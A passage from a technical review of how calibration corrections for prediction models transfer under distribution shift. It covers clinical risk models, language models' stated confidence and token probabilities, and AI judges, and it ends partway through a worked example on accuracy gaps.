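The formula works for the children with fever, where the rate had barely changed. For prostate cancer, it makes about half of the necessary correction. It would raise a man's predicted chance of an indolent cancer from 10 percent to 30 percent, whereas the fitted intercept raises it to 59 percent. For brain injury, the formula would make the predictions worse, raising a risk of 30 percent to 41 percent although the original predictions were right on average. The higher death rate in the survey evidently came from patients whose features already indicated a higher risk.

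The AUC can also be used to check for pure label shift, under which it stays the same because it depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with and without the event. *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients* tested a model from one Taiwanese hospital at four others, where the rate of kidney injury ranged from 24.9 to 67.2 percent. By the formula, a risk of 30 percent at the lowest rate corresponds to 73 percent at the highest. But the AUC was 0.81 to 0.87 at three of the hospitals and 0.76 at the one with the most kidney injury. That hospital's patients, or the way it recorded their data, must have differed in other ways too, so the calculated intercept would be provisional until the hospital had its own outcome data.

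### A stress test with two kidney-disease datasets

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how badly a correction can fail when several things change together. The study used data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5 percent of whom had chronic kidney disease. It trained five classifiers to recognise the disease using 279 of the patients, fitted the calibration maps on 60 and tested on the remaining 61. All five classifiers perfectly separated the test patients with the disease from those without it (AUC 1.00). Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, from 0.019 to 0.007.

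Eniolade then applied the corrected classifiers to 97 patients from a Boston hospital's public demonstration dataset, 23.7 percent of whom had the disease. XGBoost's ECE rose by 0.673, to 0.680, and its AUC fell to 0.579. The other four classifiers did worse. Logistic regression had an ECE of 0.761, almost the same as the 0.763 that would result from giving every patient a 100 percent probability of having the disease.

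The prevalence differed by 39 percentage points, and the Boston data lacked seven of the 24 features. Eniolade filled these in with typical values from the Indian patients, most of whom were ill. Eniolade therefore presents the comparison as a stress test, not a formal external validation, and its figures are of little use for predicting the results of an ordinary move between hospitals.

The label-shift formula could not have fixed the calibration of these classifiers, because its correction of −1.68 to the log-odds lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.995 and leaves a probability of exactly 1 unchanged. Isotonic regression on 60 well-separated patients tends to produce such extreme values. Refitting an intercept and slope on Boston patients could repair the calibration, but with an AUC of 0.579, the best map would give nearly everyone a risk of about 24 percent.

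The low AUC is suspicious because Eniolade defined the disease in Boston by a kidney-function formula based on creatinine, a blood value that the models also take as input. A model that used creatinine well should have ranked these patients well. Filling in the missing features may have obscured the information from creatinine, or the isotonic maps may have given so many patients the same probability that most of the ranking was lost.

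A correction fitted on the original data can still work on new data when the raw output is on the wrong scale everywhere. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) estimated blood pressure from the light signal of a pulse sensor. They recalibrated each estimate's uncertainty on 45 people from the original dataset and tested it on four external datasets. Temperature scaling, which here multiplies the predicted variance by one number, was among the methods with the most consistent gains across settings. Uncertainty from networks trained only to minimise squared error was not useful until it was recalibrated. Their raw uncertainty reflects disagreement between networks or repeated runs but leaves out the natural scatter of blood pressure, so it is probably too small in any dataset.

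### How many local patients an update needs

The number of events limits the precision of a local check more than the number of patients does. With n patients and an outcome rate of π, the relative standard error of the observed rate is

√( (1 − π) / (n·π) )

To estimate its event rate with a relative error of 10 percent, a hospital needs 100 patients if 50 percent of them have the event, 900 if 10 percent do, and 4,900 if 2 percent do. The last two samples contain 90 and 98 events. With 900 patients and 90 events, a hospital could tell a true rate of 10 percent from a predicted average of 13 percent, but could hardly tell it from a predicted average of 11 percent.

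The calibration slope takes more data to estimate. For a calibrated model with an AUC of about 0.76 and an outcome rate of 10 percent, the slope estimate from 900 patients has a standard error of about 0.13, so estimates between 0.74 and 1.26 are compatible with a perfect slope of 1. Halving the standard error takes 3,600 patients. General sample-size theory describes how much error extra parameters add on average, but a hospital with few events also needs to know which individual parameters it can estimate at all.

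*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline for studies with patients from several places, repeats the older advice to measure a model's performance in the new data before updating it. It also warns that a model is hard to correct with a new intercept or slope if its predictor effects differ between the two places. The hospital must then choose between a simple update that may be insufficient and a full refit that may overfit.

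### Closed testing

Vergouwe and colleagues let the data make this choice through a fixed sequence of likelihood ratio tests. The test statistic is twice the amount by which a richer model lowers the total log loss on the new patients. If the extra parameters are useless, the statistic still averages about 1 for each of them, because a richer model always fits the sample a little better. The procedure has these steps, usually with a significance level of 5 percent:

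1. Refit all coefficients and compare the result with the original model. If it is not significantly better, keep the original model.
2. Otherwise, compare the full refit with a model that has only a new intercept. If the refit is not significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the full refit with a model that has a new intercept and slope. If the refit is not significantly better, use the new intercept and slope. If it is, use the full refit.

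For prostate cancer, with 278 new patients and seven predictors, the statistic in the first step was 326 for 8 parameters, so the original model clearly needed a change. In the second step it was 7.3 for 7 parameters, which is what chance alone would produce, so the procedure chose a new intercept. A separate test of the full refit against the original would also have been highly significant, but only because the refit includes a new intercept.

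The refit would have done worse on new patients. After a correction for overfitting, its calibration slope was 0.86, or 0.76 when Vergouwe and colleagues used only the first 100 patients. The model with a new intercept had a slope of 1.01.

The procedure selected a full refit for both the 822 patients with brain injury and the 2,019 children with fever, but the refit raised the AUC by only 0.01 in each case. With enough patients, even a small change in the coefficients becomes statistically significant, so a hospital should also ask whether the better fit would affect any decision.

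With small samples, the procedure can make the opposite error, failing to update a model that needs it. In simulations with few children, it kept the original model in 65 percent of cases, although it chose a full refit when all the data were available. The order of the tests contributes to this, because with seven predictors the statistic has to exceed 15.5 in the first step, compared with 3.8 for a test of the intercept alone. A moderate error in the average risk can therefore go uncorrected. A hospital that already knows its event rate has fallen has good reason to test the intercept directly.

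Vergouwe and colleagues also simulated models that needed no update. Closed testing still changed the model in 7 or 8 percent of samples with five events per coefficient, and in 5 or 6 percent with 20. Its coefficients were much closer to the true ones than those from a full refit. In the prostate example with five events per coefficient, the mean squared error was 1.0 for closed testing and 8.0 for refitting. This comparison favours cautious updating, however, because the simulation made the original coefficients correct.

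### Updating every three months

Repeated updates can accumulate errors that a single update would not reveal. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied this with a model of death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8 percent died. Over the next six years they updated it every quarter and tested each version on the following quarter's patients. In those years 13.2 percent of patients died, and an average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

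| Quarterly update | Numbers fitted | Brier score | AUC | Slope | Slope when each update uses eight quarters of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.803 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.917 |
| Closed testing | 0 to 15 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.635 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.761 |

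With only one quarter of data, the full refit had a slope of 0.021, so differences in its predicted risk corresponded to almost no difference in actual risk. It had about four deaths for each parameter it fitted. Its Brier score was no better than the original model's.

Updating the intercept alone achieved nearly all of the possible gain. Predicting the average risk of 13.2 percent for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.115. The original model did worse than that, mainly because its predicted risks were too high. With a single quarter of data, updating the slope as well added nothing. For a model with an AUC of 0.60, a slope estimated from 60 deaths has a standard error of roughly 0.4. A model with a higher AUC would need fewer deaths for the same precision.

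Closed testing offered less protection over repeated updates than its results on single updates suggest. It changed the model in 12 of the 24 quarters, and five of those changes were full refits. At a false-alarm rate of 8 percent, 24 checks of a sound model would produce about two unnecessary updates. A bad refit also becomes the starting model for the next quarter, and its poor fit makes the tests more likely to select another large change. Comparing each new sample with both the original and the latest coefficients would reduce this risk.

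The quarterly schedule was also more favourable than real practice would allow. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model for each quarter's transplant patients using the one-year outcomes of patients from the quarter before. A hospital would have to wait for those outcomes, so its newest usable data would be at least a year old.

Updating can worsen calibration even when it uses few parameters. In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating when the event rate was constant. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, the intercept of the model without updates moved further from zero at each step, and updating became worthwhile.

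A longer window of data reduces noise but makes the updated model slower to reflect change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients to balance the two for hospitalised COVID-19 patients, whose outcomes changed quickly. The right window size also depends on the type of update. In the lung-transplant data, with a window of four quarters (about 1,800 patients), a new intercept and slope gave a calibration slope of 0.914, while a full refit gave only 0.532.

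## Language models' stated confidence across tasks and models

People ask the same language model about science, law and medicine, whereas a clinical risk model predicts one outcome for one kind of patient. The language model's accuracy can differ greatly between subjects, so a correction fitted to its stated confidence on one subject may fail on another, even though the model has not changed.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

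A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen answer letter can serve as the model's confidence. The letters have logits, like the classes of an image classifier, so temperature scaling works the same way. For longer answers, researchers often average the probabilities of all the tokens. They can also ask the model whether its own answer is correct and measure the probability of the word "True", which is called P(True).

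Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a number that the model writes next to its answer, such as 85 percent. It can be collected without access to token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. Temperature scaling normally divides logits by a temperature T, but stated confidence has no logits, so the log-odds of the stated number c are used instead. Temperature scaling then gives σ(logit(c) / T), and Platt scaling gives σ(a · logit(c) + b). A stated confidence of 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so software must replace it with a value just below 1.

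Models also use only a few distinct confidence levels. On school maths problems, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that four models mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100 percent, often in multiples of five, and that their accuracy was much lower.

### Eleven models and two sets of questions

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a correction for stated confidence transfers. Shen ran eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions). Each model answered with a letter and a whole-number confidence. For each model and question set, Shen fitted the calibration maps on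 200 questions and tested them on another 1,271 from ARC or 617 from TruthfulQA. The fitted temperature was the value between 0.1 and 100 that gave the lowest ECE.

Shen first shuffled the answer options in TruthfulQA, because the correct option was listed first in every question. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100 percent before the shuffle and 24.8 percent after it. Without the shuffle, models that favour the first option would have seemed more accurate than they were, and their fitted temperatures would have been too low.

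Calibrating Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence required a temperature of 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first leaves a stated confidence of 95 percent almost unchanged, and the second lowers it to 58 percent. For Gemma3-4B, the temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8. The temperatures differ so much because stated confidence hardly changed with accuracy. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent for every combination of model and task, while accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 percent.

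Shen also tested whether several models or question sets could share one temperature. The comparison covers the 14 combinations whose best temperature was below the search's upper limit of 100.

| Correction | Mean ECE on test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.224 |
| One temperature for everything | 0.157 |
| One temperature per question set | 0.155 |
| One temperature per model and question set | 0.072 |

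A shared temperature removed about 30 percent of the error, and a separate one for each combination of model and question set removed 68 percent. Shen concludes that knowing the task adds almost nothing, whereas knowing the model halves the error. The claim about models goes too far, because the comparison doesn't include one temperature per model across both question sets. Qwen2.5-7B would probably have done badly with such a temperature, since its best temperatures for the two sets differ by a factor of nine. The experiment does support Shen's advice to fit each combination separately.

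### When no temperature is high enough

In the other eight combinations, the best temperature was at the upper limit of the search. A higher limit would not have helped. Suppose that every stated confidence cᵢ is above one half and that the model's accuracy is below one half. Shen proves in three steps that temperature scaling cannot calibrate this model:

1. Since cᵢ > 1/2, its log-odds are positive. Dividing a positive number by any T > 0 leaves it positive, so every corrected confidence is still above 1/2.
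2. The average corrected confidence is therefore above 1/2 as well, and exceeds the accuracy by more than 1/2 − accuracy.
3. ECE adds up the absolute gaps in the bins, so it is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. It must be greater than 1/2 − accuracy.

For a model with 25 percent accuracy, the ECE stays above 0.25 at every temperature. Platt scaling doesn't have this limit because its offset b can make the log-odds negative. Suppose the model always states 95 percent confidence. The log-odds are 2.94 for that confidence and −1.10 for the model's accuracy, so Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset of −4.04 lowers the confidence to 25 percent.

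Gemma3-1B came close to this example on ARC, with an accuracy of 25.5 percent. Its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Across all eight combinations, the average ECE was 0.209 with temperature scaling and 0.062 with Platt scaling. The ECE after temperature scaling was within one percentage point of the floor in five combinations and 1.5 to 3 points above it in the other three, perhaps because of answers with a stated confidence of 100 percent. For example, if the software replaces a confidence of 1 with 0.999999, even a temperature of 100 lowers that confidence only to 0.53.

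The 50 percent floor applies to stated confidence because the correction treats each answer as either right or wrong. For token probabilities over four answer letters, the floor is 25 percent, because a very high temperature spreads the probability evenly across the letters. Temperature scaling can therefore match average confidence to accuracy on four-option questions unless the model does worse than random guessing.

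Even so, Gemma3-1B's corrected confidence barely helps in choosing which answers to trust. Its AUC, here the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.516.

Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations and a higher one in six. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, both methods raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.033, although Shen writes that Platt scaling improved every combination. That model's accuracy was 91.8 percent, with a standard error of 1.9 points on a sample of 200 questions, so a one-point increase in ECE is unsurprising.

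### Thresholds moved to another set of questions

Shen also studied a system that answers a question itself if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. On ARC, Shen chose the threshold that let the model answer as many questions as possible with an error rate of at most 20 percent. The next table shows the results of using the ARC thresholds on TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the results with a separate temperature for each question set.

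| Model | Questions answered, raw confidence | Error rate | Questions answered, own temperatures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none answered |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

With raw confidence, all five models exceeded the 20 percent budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Four of them answered nearly every question because they stated about the same confidence on TruthfulQA as on ARC, even though they made more mistakes on TruthfulQA.

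Separate temperatures nearly solved the problem for Gemma3-12B. Its AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.640, so its less confident answers were wrong more often, and the corrected threshold removed many of them. Llama3.1-8B had an AUC of only 0.519. Changing the temperature doesn't change how its answers rank by confidence, so the corrected threshold could not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

A threshold that works on 200 calibration questions may also have been lucky. Shen therefore requires a certificate, which is an upper bound on the true error rate. Suppose that n calibration questions lie above the threshold and the model gets k of them wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate u for which

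P(Binomial(n, u) ≤ k) = δ

If the true error rate were higher than u, the chance of seeing only k errors would be below δ. With δ = 0.05, the bound is too low in at most 5 percent of calibration samples. This guarantee holds only for a single threshold fixed in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that had few errors by chance, so Shen divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, one for each distinct confidence value in the calibration set.

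With 20 candidate thresholds, each has to pass at δ = 0.0025. If a threshold keeps all 200 questions, the model may get at most 24 of them wrong (12 percent) for a 20 percent error budget, and at most 8 (4 percent) for a 10 percent budget.

Only three of the 22 combinations passed at 20 percent, and none passed at 10 percent. Qwen2.5-14B passed on ARC, where it could answer 99.8 percent of the questions with a test error rate of 8.1 percent, and on TruthfulQA, where it could answer 43.6 percent with a test error rate of 14.2 percent. Qwen2.5-7B passed on ARC. Gemma3-12B did not, although its test accuracy there was slightly higher (89.2 percent compared with 87.9 percent), possibly because its calibration sample contained a few more errors.

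The certificate remains valid if the same 200 questions are also used to fit the Platt map, because a strictly increasing map doesn't change which answers fall above each possible cutoff. It does not cover isotonic regression, whose steps depend on the labels. It also assumes that future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so the certificate for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC gives no guarantee about the model's error rate on TruthfulQA.

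Shen tested only small models, and only on multiple-choice questions. To run them on a laptop, Shen used quantized versions, which store the weights with fewer digits. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* found that models with similar accuracy can differ sharply in calibration, depending on quantization and other factors. A temperature fitted to a quantized model may therefore be wrong for the original. Changing the prompt mattered less. When Shen reworded it for three models on TruthfulQA, their median stated confidence stayed at 90 to 95 percent.

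### Harder questions and larger models

Larger models are overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, following a published analysis plan. Across all tasks, the models stated an average confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6 percent. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. A temperature above 1, fitted on the logic questions, would have made the science answers even more underconfident.

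To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For being within 1 year, the average stated confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent. When the task was easy, the models tended to be underconfident.

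The five models trained to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. The reasoning models' stated confidence evidently followed difficulty more closely than that of Shen's small models. However, these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. *BAS* (2026), which also tested frontier models, found an ECE near zero on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but severe overconfidence in more challenging settings.

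### Which tasks can share a correction

Tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty. *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) reports the results of training models to state better-calibrated confidence. The tasks fell into two families, reasoning tasks and tasks in which the model mainly has to find or copy information. Training on one task helped with others in the same family, but training across families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

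The proposed remedy is to train the model with two kinds of uncertainty, one about its reasoning and one about whether it has found the right evidence. With this change, ordinary fine-tuning on examples worked across both families. A post-hoc map that receives only one confidence score cannot separate the two, because a score of 80 percent could reflect doubt about either.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) obtained more mixed results in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on a mix of academic questions, school maths and trivia. On new questions from these three sources, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. It fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones. On TruthfulQA it rose from 0.10 to 0.18, though the rise was not statistically significant. Training the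 model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly did not reliably improve its numerical confidence.

Post-hoc maps show a similar pattern. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fitted a small neural network that turns one uncertainty score into a probability that the answer is correct. They applied this method, called truth anchoring, to ten scores, including token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. The table shows the average ECE in percent for Ministral-3-8B on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (obscure people and things).

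| Map fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 27.1 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| TriviaQA | 9.6 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| SciQ | 12.6 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| PopQA | 20.6 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

Every transferred map was better than no map. On average, a map from another question set lowered the ECE by 13.9 points, about 63 percent of the 21.9-point reduction from a map fitted on the same set. But the uncorrected scores were unusually badly calibrated. Many of the ten scores are not probabilities, so almost any sensible map would have brought them closer to the right scale.

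The relationship between a score and correctness can reverse from one dataset to another. For Qwen-3-4B, the probability of the whole answer had an AUC of 0.74 on TriviaQA but 0.33 on PopQA, where the model gave wrong answers a higher probability than right ones about two thirds of the time. Any increasing map fitted on TriviaQA would preserve this wrong order. Maps fitted on PopQA raised the AUC to 0.69, which required reversing much of the order.

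### What post-training does to confidence

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. This training minimises log loss, a proper score, which favours calibrated token probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are also well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when confidence is measured by sampling several answers.

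Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which typically starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check. Two studies measured ECE after each stage. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2-7B on TriviaQA. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA medical questions.

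| Last stage of post-training | OLMo-2-7B, ECE (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 25.1 |
| RLVR | 21.2 | 25.2 |

Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose option A is right for 70 percent of similar questions and option B for the other 30 percent. A calibrated model that samples A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 70 percent of the time and earns more reward, but its token probability for A rises to 1. In the table, however, RLVR added little to the error that the earlier stages had caused.

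A temperature fitted to this Llama model before DPO would probably have been much too low afterwards. RLVR then changed the ECE so little that a temperature fitted after DPO might still have worked, although models with similar ECEs can need different temperatures.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If the base model is still calibrated, it could show how confident the post-trained model should be, without anyone labelling answers. Luo and colleagues first consider the obvious way to do this. They run both models on unlabelled multiple-choice questions and choose the temperature τ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities q closest to the base model's probabilities p, by minimising the average of

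Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ(τ))

This makes the post-trained model underconfident, and Luo and colleagues trace the problem to questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose the post-trained model gives option A a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly between the other three options, while the base model prefers option B and gives A only 0.15. Matching the base model on A would mean lowering its probability to 0.15, but even an infinite temperature lowers it only to 0.25. Every such question therefore pushes the temperature upwards without limit.

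Luo and colleagues state this result for any logits if the base model gives the chosen answer less than an even share of the probability, but that condition is not quite enough. For example, if the post-trained model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.15, 0.80, 0.025 and 0.025, the best temperature is about 1.1. The base model's most probable answer is a close second for the post-trained model, so a high temperature would make the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's less closely.

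The base model's 0.15 is also the wrong target, because it does not reflect that the post-trained model, which is usually more accurate, chose A. Luo and colleagues therefore drop all questions on which the models disagree and fit the temperature on the rest, a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

Leaving out the questions on which the models disagree creates a smaller error in the other direction. Suppose the models agree on 800 of 1,000 questions. The base model's confidence on these is 0.75, which matches the accuracy. On the other 200, the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of 0.15, but that answer is right 55 percent of the time. The post-trained model's confidence is 0.95 on all 1,000.

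| Questions used for the fit | Temperature | Corrected confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| The 800 with agreement (DACA) | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All 1,000, with labels | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

DACA is 4 points too confident because it applies the accuracy on agreed answers to disputed questions, which are usually harder. It still beats the simple method here, and would as long as the post-trained model answers more than 45 percent of the disputed questions correctly.

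DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct over 57 school and university subjects from 23.7 to 8.6 percent. Temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7 percent, but it had only a small labelled set for each subject, so this doesn't show that labels are unnecessary. DACA can also use a base model from another family. With three different base models, it lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2 percent to between 7.0 and 8.0 percent, and the best-calibrated base model gave the lowest ECE.

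Tan and colleagues use the base model to estimate confidence instead of fitting a temperature. Their first method gives the post-trained model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. This also works for free-form answers but requires running a second model each time. Their second method, BaseCal-Proj, learns a linear function that converts the post-trained model's final internal state into the state the base model would have had. Training this function requires unlabelled questions, but using it adds hardly any computation.

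For Llama-3.1-8B, these methods worked nearly as well as labelled temperature scaling on some question sets and much less well on others:

| Question set | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling with labels | Base model rereads the answer | BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.209 |
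| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.313 |

Tan and colleagues then applied corrections fitted on one of the four free-form question sets to the others. The average ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089, from 0.063 to roughly 0.15, while that of BaseCal-Proj stayed at about 0.20. They present this stability as an advantage of BaseCal-Proj, their own method, but temperature scaling still gave better calibration on average, even with a temperature fitted on a different question set.

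The approach also depends on the base model being calibrated for the task. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. Those models write long chains of reasoning, to which a base model may assign high or low probability for reasons that have little to do with whether the final answer is right.

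### Using agreement between repeated answers

Zollo and colleagues use agreement between a model's answers as a substitute for labels. The model answers each calibration question twice, and they record 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The expected value of this result is the probability that a second answer would match the first, so isotonic regression on many pairs can learn how the average probability depends on a confidence score. After the regression is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

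The study tested nine reasoning models on maths and factual questions. One version of the method applies the calibration map directly to token probabilities. Another first learns a better score from the model's internal state, then applies the map to that score.

| Data on which the map is used | Raw token probabilities, ECE | Map on token probabilities | Map on a learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
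| Same source as the calibration set | 0.197 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Maths in other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Another set of maths problems | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Another set of factual questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The simple map performed best when the test questions came from the same source as the questions used to fit it. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one set of maths problems and applied it to another, it did worse than no correction. The learned score transferred better, although on maths its advantage over the raw probabilities was small. Both versions would be overconfident if a model kept repeating the same wrong answer, because agreement between its answers would be high.

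Agreement among a model's sampled answers can also help to retrain it for a new task. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, started with a version of Qwen3-8B whose developers had rewarded it for well-calibrated stated confidence on maths problems. It was well calibrated on other maths problems, but its ECE was 0.730 on factual questions from Natural Questions. The researchers then trained it on unlabelled factual questions, rewarding it when its stated confidence was close to the share of its sampled answers that agreed. This lowered the ECE to 0.290. The original Qwen3-8B reached 0.190 after the same training, so learning calibration on maths first gave no visible advantage on factual questions.

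### A companion trained alongside the model

During RLVR, a model produces many answers that a program marks as right or wrong. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, use these marks to train CoCal, a small separate network that estimates confidence. CoCal takes the language model's internal state after each answer as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. Training CoCal does not change the language model. CoCal also uses more information than a temperature or a Platt map, because answers with the same stated confidence can have different internal states.

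CoCal learns from answers that the model gave throughout its training, including early ones with more mistakes. Ni and colleagues compared it with an identical network trained only on the finished model's answers. On five sets of maths problems, CoCal had a lower average ECE (0.096) than the other network (0.120). This is surprising, because a calibration map is normally specific to one model, so training only on the finished model's answers should fit that model better. However, four of the sets contain only 30 to 45 problems each, so the difference could be chance.

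The comparison on factual questions is more convincing because the test sets are much larger. Both networks were trained only on maths. With the training targets that worked best on this test, CoCal's average ECE was 0.104, compared with 0.176 for the network trained on the finished model's answers. Two methods that train the language model to state its own confidence scored 0.354 and 0.483. Ni and colleagues suggest that the wider range of successes and failures made CoCal more robust. This fits the earlier finding that a more varied calibration set can help under shift, even if some of its data come from a slightly different model.

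They also tested CoCal on versions of Qwen3-8B other than the one that supplied its training data. When they moved it between three stages of the same training run, the ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. On models trained with the competing method DCPO, CoCal gave better confidence estimates than DCPO's own at all three stages. On models trained with RLCR, the other competing method, it beat RLCR's own estimates at the first stage, but the results at the later stages were less consistent. RLCR makes the model write extra reasoning about its confidence, which probably changes the internal states that CoCal reads. A developer who changes how a model reasons, and not just how long it trains, should therefore collect new answers and retrain the companion.

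## AI judges and agent predictors used on new domains and new agents

Language models also estimate whether other systems' work is right. An AI judge reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, which is much cheaper than paying people to check thousands of answers. An outcome predictor reads an AI agent's first steps on a task and estimates whether the agent will succeed, so that an evaluator can stop the run early.

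Developers often want to use a judge or predictor on new domains and agents, but their labels come from ones they have already tested. A calibration map fitted on those labels may be wrong for the new domains and agents, and developers want to know whether it is before they collect new labels.

### What a difference in accuracy can reveal

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies one possible warning sign, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between two domains in the share of answers that are correct. It describes the model that wrote the answers, not the judge. If 80 percent of a model's maths answers are right but only 30 percent of its summaries are, a correction fitted on the judge's maths scores looks risky for summaries.

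The gap does put a lower limit on the error. Calibration error is the average absolute distance between the corrected score and the share of correct answers at that score. As in Shen's proof about temperature scaling, it is at least as large as the difference between the overall averages:

calibration error ≥ |share correct − mean corrected score|

Suppose the mean corrected score equals the share of correct answers in the old domain. If the share of correct answers changes by A in the new domain and the mean corrected score changes by M, the calibration error there is at least |A| − |M|. For example, if the share of correct answers falls by 30 points and the mean corrected score falls by only 10, the error is at least 20 points.

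However, a small gap proves nothing. Suppose a judge scores every answer either 0.9 or 0.3, and a developer fits a map in domain A that changes these scores to 0.80 and 0.40.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a score of 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.9 | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.3 | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Correct overall | 60% | 60% | 76% |
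| Calibration error of A's map | 0 points | 15 points | 0 points |

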